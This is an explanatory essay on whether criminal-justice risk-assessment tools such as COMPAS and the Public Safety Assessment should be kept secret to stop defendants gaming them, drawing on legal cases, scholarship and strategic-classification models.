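# Should risk-assessment algorithms in criminal justice be kept secret to prevent gaming?

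## How a risk score is made and which parts can be secret

Risk-assessment tools in criminal justice are questionnaires or formulas that turn facts about a person into an estimate of how likely that person is to offend again or miss a court date. Judges consult them when setting bail and sentencing, probation officers use them to decide how closely to supervise someone, and parole boards use them to decide whom to release early. In *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law* (2021), the philosopher Renée Jorgensen traces the practice to Chicago in 1933, where a model sorted prisoners into nine groups by facts such as marital status, work history and arrest record, and gave the parole board the rearrest rate of earlier prisoners in each group. By the end of 2019, according to the advocacy group Community Justice Exchange (2019), at least 41 US states and 1,000 counties had adopted such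 tools for pretrial decisions, with more than 150 to choose from.

Many of these tools are partly secret, so a defendant may learn the score without seeing how it was calculated. One defence of this secrecy is that people who know the formula will game it by changing what the tool records about them, which gets them a better score without making them any less of a risk. Critics reply that secrecy hides mistakes and unfair treatment, and that nobody can contest a score without being able to inspect how it was made. An algorithm has several parts, and an agency can publish some and withhold others, though both sides tend to talk as if the whole thing must be either open or closed.

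### From facts to a score

Developers start with the records of people whose later conduct they already know. They look for facts that correlated with new arrests or missed court dates and keep the best predictors. Each fact they keep becomes an item with a weight, the number of points or the coefficient that determines how much the item counts.

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a pretrial tool commissioned by the Laura and John Arnold Foundation, is a simple example of how a risk score is made. According to a Stanford Law School factsheet (2019), the developers gathered 1.5 million cases from nearly 300 jurisdictions and dropped about half of them, some for missing data and some because the defendant had stayed in jail. They explored hundreds of facts and kept nine. They set the weights using logistic regression, a standard method for estimating how much each fact raises the odds of an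 outcome, then rounded the results so that staff could score people easily.

The commercial equivalent is not much more elaborate. COMPAS is a suite of assessments from the company Northpointe, which now trades as equivant. A second factsheet, on the COMPAS pretrial scale, from Stanford Law School (2019), includes the company's own documentation, and the whole model fits on one line:

score = a + (w₁ × item 1) + (w₂ × item 2) + … + (w₈ × item 8)

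Here *a* is a constant and each *w* is a weight. Northpointe derived the original version of the scale from 2,831 felony defendants in Kent County, Michigan.

In an invented example, a county scores Marvin, a 27-year-old awaiting trial, on five items.

| Item (invented) | Type | Marvin's facts | Code × weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First arrest before age 18 (no 0, yes 1) | Static | Arrested at 16 | 1 × 3 | 3 |
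| Missed court dates (count, up to 3) | Static | Two | 2 × 2 | 4 |
| Past jail sentence over 30 days (no 0, yes 1) | Static | None | 0 × 2 | 0 |
| No job or school place (no 0, yes 1) | Dynamic | Out of work | 1 × 2 | 2 |
| Drug use in the past month (no 0, yes 1) | Dynamic, self-report | He says yes | 1 × 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | | | | **10** |

The county treats 0 to 4 points as low risk, 5 to 8 as medium and 9 to 14 as high, so Marvin is high risk. The cut-off at nine matters as much as the weights do. If he found a job, he would fall to eight points and become medium risk. If a clerk had counted one missed hearing twice, correcting the file would have the same effect. If he had lied about the drugs, he would have nine points and the judge would still see "high".

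The types in the second column classify facts in two ways. Static facts, such as age at first arrest, are ones the person can no longer change, while dynamic facts, such as employment, are ones they still can. Self-report means that the fact comes from the person's own answers in an interview or questionnaire. Marvin's answer about drugs is both dynamic and self-reported, and a static fact is also self-reported if the officer asks about it and never looks it up. Current age changes every year, but not because of anything the person does, so for the purposes of gaming it behaves like a static item.

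Tools mix these types in very different proportions. The PSA needs no interview, and its developers reported that adding interview answers did not improve its predictions. On the COMPAS pretrial scale, two of the eight items (employment and time at the current address) need an interview, and staff can take the rest from court records and case files.

Weights can produce results that surprise even the people who run the tool. The *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012), Northpointe's manual for staff, describes a hypothetical 51-year-old man whose history of violence puts him in the top tenth of offenders. His score for future violence is only 3 out of 10, largely because he is middle-aged and his first arrest was at 33. If he were 25 and his first arrest had been at 16, his score would be 8.

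The tool then converts the sum into a form that officials can read quickly. The PSA converts its points for missed court dates and for new arrests into two scales from 1 to 6, and its points for violent arrests into a yes-or-no flag. COMPAS compares the raw sum with those of a reference group of offenders and reports which tenth the person falls into, so a 4 means that about 60% of the group had higher sums. Each agency picks its reference group from a set that includes prison, jail and probation populations, so the same answers can produce different scores in different counties.

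Officials use the result in different ways. According to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *How the PSA Works*, counties that adopt the PSA first write a local table matching scores to conditions of release. The judge can still depart from that table. Northpointe tells agencies to expect staff to disagree with the computed risk in about 10% of cases, and encourages staff to override it in those cases and write down why.

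### The layers of disclosure

Even whether an agency uses a risk-assessment tool, and which one, can be confidential. When the Stanford researchers asked where the COMPAS pretrial scale was in use, equivant answered that two California counties had it but that its customer contracts prohibited naming them.

The next part is the list of items, the facts that count toward the score. It is often easy to find, even for proprietary tools. According to The Appeal's *Risk Assessment Explained*, the questionnaires and training manuals for even some of the most locked-down tools are freely available. The list shows which facts count but not how much each one counts. With the list alone, Marvin could easily suppose that his answer about drugs had ruined his score.

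The answers an official entered for a particular person are separate from the blank questionnaire. Publishing them would be a serious breach of privacy. Showing them to the person they describe seems harmless and is the most direct way to catch a clerical error, yet agencies withhold them too. In February 2025 Donald Lynch, a prisoner in Kentucky, asked for a copy of his risk assessment. The prison agreed to give him his name and number, the date, the assessor's name, the type and status of the assessment, and his final scores, but blacked out the questions, his responses and the scoring. The Kentucky Attorney General's *25-ORD-090* (2025) upheld the redactions because state law makes information that probation and parole officers gather privileged, and because the assessment is under copyright and a contract forbids the state to share it with third parties.

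Weights are the layer that vendors guard most closely. Equivant told the Stanford researchers that the items of its pretrial scale were public, while the weights were open only to "licensed users and stakeholders". The COMPAS manual prints the equation for the violence score with the letter *w* standing where every number should be. (The company has since called that equation an informal description, so its form may be incomplete as well.)

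The manual omits the weights but prints in full the cut-offs, which are the thresholds between categories. A raw general-recidivism score above −0.40 puts a person in the fifth decile of the combined reference group, where "medium" begins. Outsiders cannot calculate the raw score without the weights, so the published threshold is of little use to a person whose score is above it.

Development data are the records the developers used to build the tool. Few people could make much use of them, but they show whose cases the tool is based on. Both the PSA and the COMPAS pretrial scale, for example, were built only from records of defendants whom courts had released, so the data don't show what people who stayed in jail would have done if released. An agency can describe the data without publishing individual files, as most public documentation does.

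Validation results show how well a tool's predictions matched what people later did. The PSA's developers published a failure rate for each score. In their data, 10% of defendants with the lowest new-crime score had a new offence on record, compared with 55% of those with the highest. In 2019, equivant knew of no published study of the COMPAS pretrial scale beyond its own development work. That work suggested that the model without age as an item would rank a defendant who failed above one who did not about 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A vendor can release figures like these without revealing any of the tool's weights.

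The last layer is the code that calculates the score. For a short formula, publishing the code adds little once the items, weights and cut-offs are public, because anyone can redo the arithmetic. It does let people check that the program matches the manual.

Each of these layers can also be open to some people and closed to others. Equivant's researchers point out that every agency using COMPAS has full access to the risk variables, the logic and the scoring. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, reply that "the agency" does not include the person being scored.

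### Secrecy is a choice

Tools that do much the same job differ widely in how much of them is public. The weights in COMPAS are not public. Neither are those in the Level of Service Inventory-Revised (LSI-R), an interview-based tool common in probation and prisons. Its publisher, Multi-Health Systems, has a policy of not letting the people assessed have copies of any test items, manuals or scoring keys. The PSA is free, and Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) prints every item, point and conversion table in four pages. A defendant can see there that two missed court dates in the past two years account for four of the seven possible points for failure to appear. PATTERN, the federal prison system's tool, is public because the First Step Act of 2018 requires the Justice Department to review, validate and release it every year, as the National Institute of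 Justice notes.

The mathematics of a risk score does not require secrecy, and the best evidence for this comes from equivant itself. In 2018 the company's research division designed a pretrial tool for California by modifying the pretrial scale whose weights the company was keeping secret. The new tool had seven unweighted items, and the division promised that the calculation would be transparent to defendants, judges and attorneys. Publishers also can't always keep scoring details secret. In 2019 the privacy organisation EPIC used a public records request to obtain Idaho's annotated LSI-R scoresheet and a detailed scoring guide (EPIC 2019).

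### Three reasons for keeping a tool secret

Another reason given for secrecy is that the people being scored could game the test. Multi-Health Systems makes a version of this argument in its disclosure policy, which covers psychological tests generally. It says the integrity of a test could suffer if its items and scoring were readily available. This is an argument about accuracy, and at most it justifies secrecy about facts a person can alter or misreport. It gives no reason to keep anything from an independent auditor, who isn't being scored.

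Trade secrecy protects commercially valuable information from competitors when its owner keeps it confidential. Multi-Health Systems claims this protection for its items and scoring keys in the same policy that raises its concern about test integrity. Trade secrecy can cover information that the concern about test integrity does not, such as the weight given to age at first arrest, which nobody can game. A company could also show that weight to a defendant's lawyer and still protect its commercial interest, if a court ordered the lawyer not to pass it on. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court required presentence reports containing a COMPAS score to warn judges that the company had cited the tool's proprietary nature to withhold how it weighs its factors. Kentucky's reliance on copyright and contract is a roughly similar argument, although copyright restricts copying and does not depend on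 secrecy. The state's privilege for officers' information is separate and has nothing to do with the formula.

The third reason, technical complexity, is that the tool is too intricate for disclosure to mean anything. This is a weak argument, because a defence expert could still test a formula that few people understand. It is also untrue of most tools now in use. Jorgensen describes the majority as straightforward statistics on a fairly small set of recorded facts, and distinguishes them from newer machine-learning systems that search large databases for patterns, where the argument has more force. When a 2018 study described COMPAS as using 137 inputs, equivant objected in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that the risk assessment "has six inputs only" and that most of the 137 questions served to identify a person's needs. The score is a weighted sum of its inputs. Some of the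 six are themselves scales that combine several answers, which is probably why Rudin and colleagues count up to 26 questions behind the violence score.

Complex models don't seem to be more accurate either. Rudin and colleagues cite studies in which elaborate machine-learning models predicted reoffending no better than very simple rules. Their example of such a rule predicts arrest for men aged 19 or 20, for anyone aged 21 or 22 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. They don't recommend using it, but anyone can see what it does and object to it. They call COMPAS, by contrast, a black box "because it is proprietary". The remaining reasons for keeping weights secret are to prevent gaming and to protect trade secrets, and only the first is meant to make the scores themselves better.

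## The argument that secrecy prevents gaming

Officials who defend secret scoring usually say only that people would game the tool if they knew how it worked. In *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, the law professors Cofone and Strandburg (2019) collected examples of this argument from police forces, tax authorities, lenders and insurers, and found that the people who make it rarely spell out the advantages and disadvantages it relies on. The full argument has six steps.

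1. People can learn the rule that scores them.
2. They can change the facts that the tool records about them.
3. The change leaves their real risk where it was.
4. Enough people do this to make decisions worse.
5. Keeping the rule secret stops them.
6. The harm that secrecy prevents is greater than the good that openness would do, and no narrower measure would prevent it.

The argument fails if any one of these is false. Marvin, the invented defendant whose ten points made him high risk, illustrates how they fit together. He reads in a published manual that having no job adds two points to his score, so he asks a cousin who runs a garage to sign a letter saying that he works there. The officer records him as employed, and his score drops to eight, which is medium risk, though he is as likely to miss court as before.

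Suppose the county has 300 defendants rated medium, of whom 20% would fail if released (by missing court or committing a new offence), and 200 rated high, of whom 40% would. If 50 typical members of the high group produce letters like Marvin's, the medium group grows to 350 and its expected failures rise from 60 to 80, which raises its failure rate from 20% to about 23%. A judge who releases everyone rated medium now releases 50 people she would otherwise have held, and about 20 of them fail. If the county had kept its weights secret, Marvin might not have known which lie to tell. The last step is to compare those 20 failures with the benefits of openness, such as defendants catching scoring errors.

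Not every response to a published formula is gaming. *The Algorithm Game* (Bambauer and Zarsky, 2018) gives the example of a health score based on fitness-tracker data. Someone who straps the tracker to a dog is gaming the score, but someone who starts exercising isn't. Likewise, if Marvin took a real job and it made him more likely to turn up to court, his lower score would be correct.

The argument is stronger for formulas than for human judges. Cofone and Strandburg, who are mostly sceptical of it, concede that one algorithm can replace many human decision-makers, so a trick that works on it once works in every case it handles. A judge who notices that defendants have started wearing suits can also stop giving them credit for it, whereas a formula returns the same result for the same inputs until someone changes it. Cofone and Strandburg's main reassurance is that models with many interacting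 inputs are hard to game, because a person would have to change many things at once. This is little help in courts, where most tools simply add up a few inputs.

Some kinds of disclosure would help people game an algorithm more than others, as the legal scholar Tal Zarsky explains in *Transparent Predictions* (2013), which the think tank IEET has summarized. Details of the underlying data are of little use if the dataset is vast, and only people with technical skills can exploit source code. Knowing which facts the government treats as warning signs would help most. Zarsky adds that disclosure could also cause harm unrelated to gaming. If charitable giving correlated with tax evasion and the government announced it, honest people might give less to avoid attention. If a risk-assessment tool counted drug treatment as a sign of a drug problem, disclosing this could similarly discourage people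 from seeking treatment.

The claim that no narrower measure would work looks like the weakest step, since the officer could have telephoned the garage. But the alternatives have drawbacks too. Bambauer and Zarsky list other measures a designer can take, including collecting more data, making the model more complex, changing it often, and relying on facts that people can't easily alter. They doubt that any of these would make a tool as accurate as it would be if nobody gamed it, and some of them shift errors onto other people. If a county dropped employment from its tool and gave more weight to neighbourhood, people in poor neighbourhoods would get higher risk scores because others had lied about their jobs. A defender of secrecy can therefore say that hiding the formula lets a tool keep counting things a person can change, which is fairer to someone who really has changed. This is probably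 the best case for secrecy in the courts, though agencies seldom make it.

### Who has made the argument

The best-known version of this argument comes from William Stuntz, a Harvard professor of criminal law, who described law enforcement as "a game of cat and mouse" in *The New Republic* in 2006. In the passage, which Cofone and Strandburg quote at length, Stuntz wrote that the police easily beat ordinary criminals, most of whom are "not too bright". He was worried about terrorists, who are clever and motivated enough to study any tactic the public debates. Most people scored by bail and parole tools are not terrorists, so by Stuntz's reasoning there is little danger that they will game the tools.

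Police agencies have applied the argument more widely. The head of the FBI's tracking technology unit said in an affidavit that discussing cell-site simulators, which police use to track mobile phones, would let defendants work out the equipment's limits and develop countermeasures. When plaintiffs challenging stop-and-frisk in New York asked for the police department's data on stops, the department objected that the data would reveal its methods, including where and how often officers stopped people. Anyone judging whether the stops were lawful would also need to know these facts.

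Zarsky made a related point about tax audits, drawing on Bernard Harcourt's book *Against Prediction* (2007). If the tax authority publicly reveals the criteria it uses to target audits, people who don't meet them learn that they are unlikely to be caught, and some start to cheat. The harm here is a loss of deterrence rather than gaming in the strict sense, because these people really do become more likely to break the law. The equivalent in court would be a person with a clean record who offends because he knows that his score will get him released. This seems a far-fetched reason to hide a formula, because any defence lawyer could already tell him that courts treat first offenders more leniently.

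Joshua Kroll and colleagues, in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), give the examples that later writers cite most often: tax cheats who could game the choice of returns to audit, and terrorists who could game airport screening. They accept the danger of gaming but reject the claim that total secrecy is the only answer, concluding that such systems "may need to be partly opaque". In a summary of the same work, also called *Accountable Algorithms* (2016), they say that an agency can be held to account even for a wholly secret system, if reviewers first decide what they need to know about it and the designers make sure reviewers can find it out.

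British government departments have used this argument to refuse requests for information. Alexandra Sinclair of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, describes three cases. In 2020 the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration recommended that the Home Office publish as much as it could about a tool for sorting visitor visa applications. The Home Office refused, saying that publication would help "unscrupulous parties" manipulate the immigration system. The Department for Work and Pensions would not name any of the factors in its benefit fraud detection system, after disabled people in Manchester reported that the department had investigated them repeatedly. When the Public Law Project asked which risk factors the Home Office used to identify possible sham marriages, the department disclosed some and withheld the rest, citing a "gaming risk".

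Sinclair complains that departments use gaming as a blanket excuse without asking which factors anyone could manipulate. For example, campaigners alleged that the visa tool used nationality. Applicants can't change their nationality to influence the algorithm, so disclosing that factor wouldn't have helped anyone cheat, and it would have let the public debate whether nationality belonged in the tool. The Home Office suspended the tool after a legal challenge.

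### Where US law accepts it

Congress wrote the argument into the Freedom of Information Act, the federal law that lets anyone request government records. Exemption 7(E) lets agencies withhold techniques and procedures for law enforcement investigations or prosecutions. It also lets them withhold guidelines for such work if disclosure "could reasonably be expected to risk circumvention of the law". The exemption does not require agencies to withhold any of these records.

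The wording fits a bail or parole score badly. An agency could argue that a risk-assessment tool is a guideline, but deciding whether to release someone is neither an investigation nor, in any ordinary sense, a prosecution. The Act also applies only to federal agencies, whereas most risk-assessment tools belong to states and counties, which have their own records laws. Some courts had let federal agencies use Exemption 2, which covers internal personnel rules, to withhold anything that might help people get round the law, but the Supreme Court rejected that reading in *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011).

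The clearest example of a lawful secret score is the Discriminant Inventory Function (DIF), which the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US federal tax authority, uses to help decide which tax returns to audit. Cofone and Strandburg point out that Americans can find out their credit scores but not their DIF scores, because the IRS withholds both the formula and the individual results. In *Huene v. US Department of the Treasury* (2012), a federal judge in California accepted the reason for this secrecy, suggesting that taxpayers who saw their scores could learn to lower them and avoid an audit. The ruling therefore covers people's own scores as well as the formula.

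Even in taxation, the last step of the argument is open to dispute. Blank and Osofsky (2024) argue that choosing whom to audit involves value judgments and has no purely technical answer, and that the IRS makes this choice with few legal guidelines, little advance oversight and little public discussion. They trace recurring controversies over whom the agency targets to this lack of accountability. According to TRAC's *Dangers Posed by IRS Secrecy*, many IRS officials long regarded openness in general as a threat to enforcement, but top executives under Charles Rossotti, who ran the agency from 1997 to 2002, came to see it as a key to their work because the tax system depends on millions of people complying voluntarily.

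### Finding offenders and scoring defendants

Most of these examples involve the government choosing whom to investigate. The tax authority doesn't know which taxpayers are cheating, and it will never examine most returns. A cheat who learns how to keep his DIF score low may escape attention. Secrecy also makes every taxpayer a little unsure of avoiding an audit, which deters some people the agency would never have audited.

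A defendant at a bail hearing is in a different position because the court already knows who he is. It has his record, and an officer can check what he says about his job and address. The score is a forecast about someone already identified, so knowing the formula can't help him avoid detection.

Secrecy also harms a wrongly scored defendant much more than a wrongly scored taxpayer. DIF only selects returns for a closer look. The tax a person owes still depends on published law, and he can dispute the amount with the auditor. An honest taxpayer with a high score has to go through an audit. A bail score can influence the decision to jail someone, and a person in jail has no chance to prove the forecast wrong by coming back to court.

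In some ways, however, the case for secrecy is stronger in criminal justice than in tax enforcement. A defendant has more to gain from a better score than almost any taxpayer does, and a prisoner may have years to prepare for a parole interview. A dangerous person who games his way to release can do more harm than a tax cheat. The IEET summary of Zarsky's argument lists parole decisions, tax audits and counter-terrorism as legitimate aims that openness might undermine, but it mentions no difference when the government already has the person in custody.

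US law also limits secrecy once the state acts against a particular person. Bambauer and Zarsky note that police can't realistically fight gaming by hiding their reasons, because the Constitution requires them to explain every arrest and most stops and searches. Police must do this even though drug rings learn from the explanations. The comparison with risk-assessment algorithms is imperfect, since an officer who explains one search doesn't publish the whole profile that led to it. Still, the risk of teaching criminals something has not excused the state from giving reasons.

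*When it comes to criminal justice AI, we need transparency and accountability*, from the think tank R Street, argues that a government buying risk-assessment tools, unlike an ordinary firm, has constitutional duties of due process and equal protection. The article responds to Curt Levey and Ryan Hagemann, who had argued in the *Wall Street Journal* against requiring openness. By R Street's account, their case rested on the opacity of machine learning and the protection of trade secrets, and didn't mention gaming. That omission is surprising if gaming is the main danger of publishing these tools.

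### Four ways to game a tool

Bambauer and Zarsky divide gaming into four strategies: avoidance, altered conduct, obfuscation and altered input. Their main criminal justice example is a set of guidelines from Operation Pipeline, a project to catch drug couriers on US highways. Under the guidelines, officers were to be suspicious of a driver travelling alone between major cities with a single key on the keyring, fast-food bags in the car and an air freshener.

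Avoidance means staying out of the system's reach. Couriers can take roads that the police don't patrol, and large drug operations know better than innocent travellers where those roads are. Defendants can do little of this in court. At most, a defendant can refuse an interview, but his criminal record stays in the file.

Altered conduct means changing one's behaviour so that the tool records the change, without becoming any less of a risk. A drug ring can tell its drivers to clear out the wrappers and add keys to their key rings. Similarly, a prisoner can sign up for a course because it earns points and learn nothing from it. This strategy does carry over to risk assessment, but it is hard to tell apart from genuine improvement, since some people who enrol for the points will benefit anyway.

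Obfuscation means flooding the system with misleading signals, usually with the help of many people. A criminal ring could send out decoy cars full of rubbish, or pay a petrol station to hand out free air fresheners to everyone. In 2016 more than a million Facebook users checked in at Standing Rock, the site of a pipeline protest in North Dakota, because of a rumour that police were using check-ins to identify protesters. Courts face little risk from this, because they score each person from that person's own file.

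Altered input means falsifying what the tool records, as with Marvin's letter or denying drug use in an interview. Bambauer and Zarsky's own example is the psychopathy test that many parole boards use. They predict that if some psychopaths learn which answers look healthy, the results will become so noisy that parole decisions are close to random. They report no evidence that this has happened, and one of their footnotes even cites a review which found that psychopaths probably do no better than other people on lie detector tests.

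The remaining risk of gaming in court therefore comes from defendants giving false answers or making empty gestures. How much they gain by knowing the formula depends on which factors the tool counts and who checks them.

### When gaming may be justified

Bambauer and Zarsky use "gaming" as a neutral term, whereas the argument for secrecy depends on gaming being harmful. People often game systems, for instance by taking crash courses for college admission tests, and Bambauer and Zarsky suspect that observers call it cheating mainly when poor people do it. They see some value in gaming because it gives people some control over how others judge them. Gaming can also do good as a form of resistance, when people defeat the detection methods of a state that uses criminal law to persecute a group.

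Gaming can also make a score more accurate. Suppose Marvin has no job because he looks after his mother full time, which keeps him out of trouble. The tool counts him as unemployed and adds two points. If he takes a job at his cousin's garage that exists only on paper, he misleads the officer, but his new score may be closer to the truth. Cofone and Strandburg accept that strategic behaviour can benefit society when it corrects an algorithm's errors. A rule that let Marvin explain his circumstances would correct the error without the lie, but he could ask for that only if he knew what the tool counted.

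Criminal procedure already protects some gaming at the expense of accuracy. Bambauer and Zarsky describe the right to a jury trial as partly a right to game, because defence lawyers know that juries can be easier to sway than judges. Courts also forbid police from treating a refusal to consent to a search as evidence of guilt, even though people with something to hide have the most reason to refuse.

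Van den Boom makes the most radical proposal in *The right to game AI-systems* (2026), arguing that people should have a right to game systems that make high-stakes decisions about them. She presents this as a speculative idea meant to provoke debate and says it is not legally enforceable. In her example, an insurer sets a driver's premium using a tracking device in the car. An imaginary dashboard shows the driver every data point and its weight, such as 35% for hard braking and 25% for driving late at night, and lets her test how a change would affect the price.

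Much of what van den Boom's driver does isn't strictly gaming. A person who brakes less sharply is probably a safer driver, and the insurer should want her to know that. The proposal is more persuasive as a right to see the formula and respond to it than as a right to deceive the system. Van den Boom accepts that the right can't be absolute because, for example, customers who learn the threshold below which an insurer won't investigate a claim could inflate small claims to just under it. Under her test, the right applies when the stakes are high, the system scores the individual, and a claim of trade secrecy hides inequality more than it serves innovation. A proprietary bail score meets the first two conditions, and critics would say it also meets the third.

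The strongest objection to any right to game is that gaming harms other people. Bambauer and Zarsky point out that people who game a system shift burdens onto those who can't or won't. Some people refuse to lie on principle, and others lack the time, money or education to work out the rules. On the highway, once organised couriers have learned the profile, a larger share of the drivers whom police stop are innocent. In Marvin's county, false letters would make a recorded job a weaker sign of low risk. The developers would then give it less weight when they next updated the tool, and a defendant with a real job would lose some of the credit for it.

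Secrecy doesn't fully protect that defendant either. Bambauer and Zarsky observe that when designers keep changing a model to frustrate gamers, the most determined and best-resourced gamers still work it out. Much the same is likely to happen with a secret score. A repeat offender who has sat through the interview five times, or whose lawyer has seen hundreds of results, has a better idea of which answers help than a first-time defendant with an overworked public defender. Publishing the items would at least give both the same information.

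## When knowing the formula helps someone cheat

Computer scientists model gaming as a choice in which a person weighs the value of a better score against the effort or money needed to get it. The standard version, *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015), describes a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule for sorting people, and Contestant sees the rule and can change his features before Jury applies it. In the paper's example, a school favours applicants with many books at home because the number of books predicts success at school. Parents who hear about this can fill an attic with books that nobody reads.

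Applied to a risk score, the model has each person choose the version of the facts that gives the highest value of

B × 1[s(x′) < t] − c(x, x′)

Here *x* stands for the person's true facts and *x′* for the facts in the record. The score is *s*, and *t* is the cut-off below which a person counts as low risk. The term 1[s(x′) < t] equals 1 if the recorded facts give a score below the cut-off and 0 otherwise. *B* is the benefit of the low category, and *c* combines the money, effort and danger of getting caught involved in passing *x* off as *x′*. Someone will alter the record if some alteration gets the score below *t* with *c* less than *B*.

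Marvin wants to get from high risk to medium. For him, *x* includes having no job, *x′* includes the fake job at his cousin's garage, and *c* is a favour from the cousin plus the risk that the officer will check. Hardt and colleagues give every Contestant the same benefit of 2, the gap between −1 for a rejection and +1 for an acceptance. In court, the benefit may be months of freedom for one defendant and almost nothing for another whom the judge would release anyway.

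### The people near the cut-off

In another invented county, scores run from 0 to 10, anyone below 5 is low risk, and the items people can alter are worth at most 2 points in total. Someone who truly scores 5 or 6 can get below 5. Someone who scores 7 can only get down to 5, and someone who scores 4 is already low risk. Suppose 30% of the people at every score have something they could alter.

| True score | People | Able to alter an item | Able to change category |
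|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 480 | 144 | 0 |
| 5 or 6 | 220 | 66 | 66 |
| 7 to 10 | 300 | 90 | 0 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **300** | **66** |

Publishing the whole formula could therefore change at most 66 decisions in 1,000. The true number would be smaller, because some people in those cases would find lying too risky, and others would lie even if the formula were secret, since it's easy to guess that having a job looks good.

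The result depends heavily on how many points people can alter. If alterable items were worth 5 points, everyone scoring from 5 to 9 could get below the cutoff. A county can do most of this calculation for its own tool, because it knows its score distribution and how many points each item is worth. The share of people who could and would alter an item is much harder to estimate.

In Hardt and colleagues' model, the Jury keeps the rule public, works out how far people will go to game it, and moves the cut-off by that much. Suppose people who score below 5 are rated low, and everyone in the county could shave off 2 points. Moving the cut-off to 3 would undo the gaming completely, because a person who truly scores 4 would get down to 2 and be rated low, while a person who truly scores 5 would only get down to 3 and not be rated low. Hardt and colleagues prove that a method of this kind gets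 close to the best possible accuracy when the costs of gaming have a simple form (roughly, when every state of affairs has a fixed value and the cost of a change is the difference between the two values). With arbitrary costs, even finding a nearly optimal rule is computationally intractable.

This remedy would work badly in court because it relies on everyone gaming the score. Suppose 200 of the county's low-risk people score 3 or 4. With the cut-off at 3, the 60 who can alter something must do so to be rated correctly, and the other 140 are rated too high. The county would misjudge 140 people to stop 66 from gaming, so it would do better to tolerate the 66.

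### Three tests for harmful gaming

Hardt and colleagues measure accuracy against a person's original features, so their model treats every change as gaming, even when a prisoner finds real work. Cofone and Strandburg fill this gap with three tests. Disclosure does harm only if the proxy is a loose measure of what the decision-maker cares about, the person can alter it and would find it worthwhile to do so, and the alteration leads to a wrong decision.

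Cofone and Strandburg describe a hypothetical parole tool that relies on a chain of proxies. The data in the file stand in for facts about the prisoner, sometimes badly, since a clerk may mistype the number of arrests or a cash job may appear in no database. Those facts stand in for the likelihood of rearrest, and rearrest stands in for what the board wants to know, whether the prisoner will commit a violent crime. A prisoner can try to change the data or the facts, but he has no influence over the developers' decision to predict rearrest. They conclude that agencies should generally publish what their tools predict, because nobody can game that choice and the public can then argue about whether rearrest is a fair substitute for violent crime.

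To decide how easily a person can alter a piece of information, they borrow a distinction from the economist Michael Spence's work on job markets between signals, which the person can influence, and indices, which he can't. In one of their examples, an employer prefers tall people for restocking shelves. If an applicant who is 5 feet 1 inch learns this, she can't change her height, but she can point out that short people are good at stocking the lower shelves.

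In a risk-assessment tool, static items are usually indices and dynamic items are usually signals, but this depends on how the fact gets into the file. Age at first arrest is an index if the officer copies it from court records and a signal if he asks the person being assessed. Cofone and Strandburg seem to overlook this when they list drug addiction among the features that people are unlikely to game because it is so hard to change. Someone can easily deny an addiction in an interview without overcoming it.

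They reply that decision-makers expect this sort of lie and can rely on outside records instead. They also point out that an agency that asks a question has already revealed that the answer probably matters. Publishing the interview questions therefore tells a defendant little that he won't learn by sitting through the interview.

Some signals are useful even though people can influence them. A signal is informative if it is easy to send for people who have the quality it is meant to show and hard for people who don't. An employee who says "I'll work very hard if you promote me" has told the employer nothing, because anyone can say it. If she works hard for several weeks after hearing about the vacancy, she has at least shown that she can, although she may slack off once promoted. Similarly, a defendant's promise to come to court carries almost no information, but a record of kept appointments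 carries some.

The last test excludes genuine improvement, such as leaving a gang, and lies that correct a flaw in the tool. In Cofone and Strandburg's example of such a lie, a person with a drug problem is likely to be rearrested for a drug offence but not for violence. If the board only wants to hold violent people, her lie about drugs leads to the right decision. But a policy of allowing such lies is hard to accept, since a dangerous person can tell the same lie and the board can't distinguish the two.

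### How checking changes the choice

Whether people game an item or improve on it also depends on how often someone checks. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) adds checking to the standard model. The expected loss from lying becomes what it takes to tell the lie, plus the chance of detection times what the person loses if caught.

They give the example of a loan applicant who falls just short of qualifying. Getting the loan is worth 1 to her and getting caught in a lie is worth −1, so being caught leaves her 2 worse off than getting the loan. She can earn a credential that would qualify her, at a cost of 0.6, or inflate the assets she reports, at a cost of 0.2. If the lender catches 5% of such lies, the expected cost of lying is 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3, which is less than 0.6, so she lies. With the same applicant and scoring rule, a 40% detection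 rate raises the expected cost to 0.2 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.0, so she earns the credential instead. The two options cost the same at a detection rate of 20%, and above that rate she is better off earning the credential.

This result also applies to defendants, but less favourably. A person arrested on Friday for a hearing on Monday can't find a real job in between, so he can't improve his score honestly. On the same figures, he would stand to gain the full value of 1 by lying, and the county would have to catch 40% of lies to deter him. In this example, tools that score people within days of arrest need about twice as much checking as tools that give people time to improve.

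Ebrahimi and Franceschetti assume that people know how often the agency checks, and the deterrent depends on that knowledge, so a county that relied on checking would want to publicise its checks. Any check will sometimes flag an honest person, so checking more often than is needed to deter lying only adds false accusations. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti also find that a firm which doesn't bear the harm of false accusations prefers rare checks with severe penalties, while a planner who counts everyone's welfare prefers frequent checks with mild ones. For a county, the planner's approach would mean routinely phoning employers and punishing lies mildly, rather than jailing the occasional liar.

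The model also weakens an argument for secrecy, that an open tool must stop counting anything people can fake. If the lender verifies assets often enough, it can include them in its formula again and still keep the formula public.

### What secrecy does to the sum

If the formula is secret, the person doesn't know whether a given change will work, so he has to multiply the benefit by his own estimate of the chance that it will:

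B × q(x′) − c(x, x′)

Here *q(x′)* is the person's own estimate of the probability that the altered facts will get him below the cut-off. Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues build a model on this idea in *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024). Secrecy discourages gaming by keeping *q* low.

The formula implies that secrecy deters lying least when the stakes are highest. Suppose a lie has a downside of 10 units. If being rated low-risk is worth 20, a defendant will lie only if he thinks the chance of success is above 50%. If it is worth 1,000, a 2% chance is enough. A defendant facing months in jail is much closer to the second case, so an easy, low-risk lie is worth trying even if he has little idea how the tool works. Secrecy may still deter lies that take a lot of effort or carry a serious penalty.

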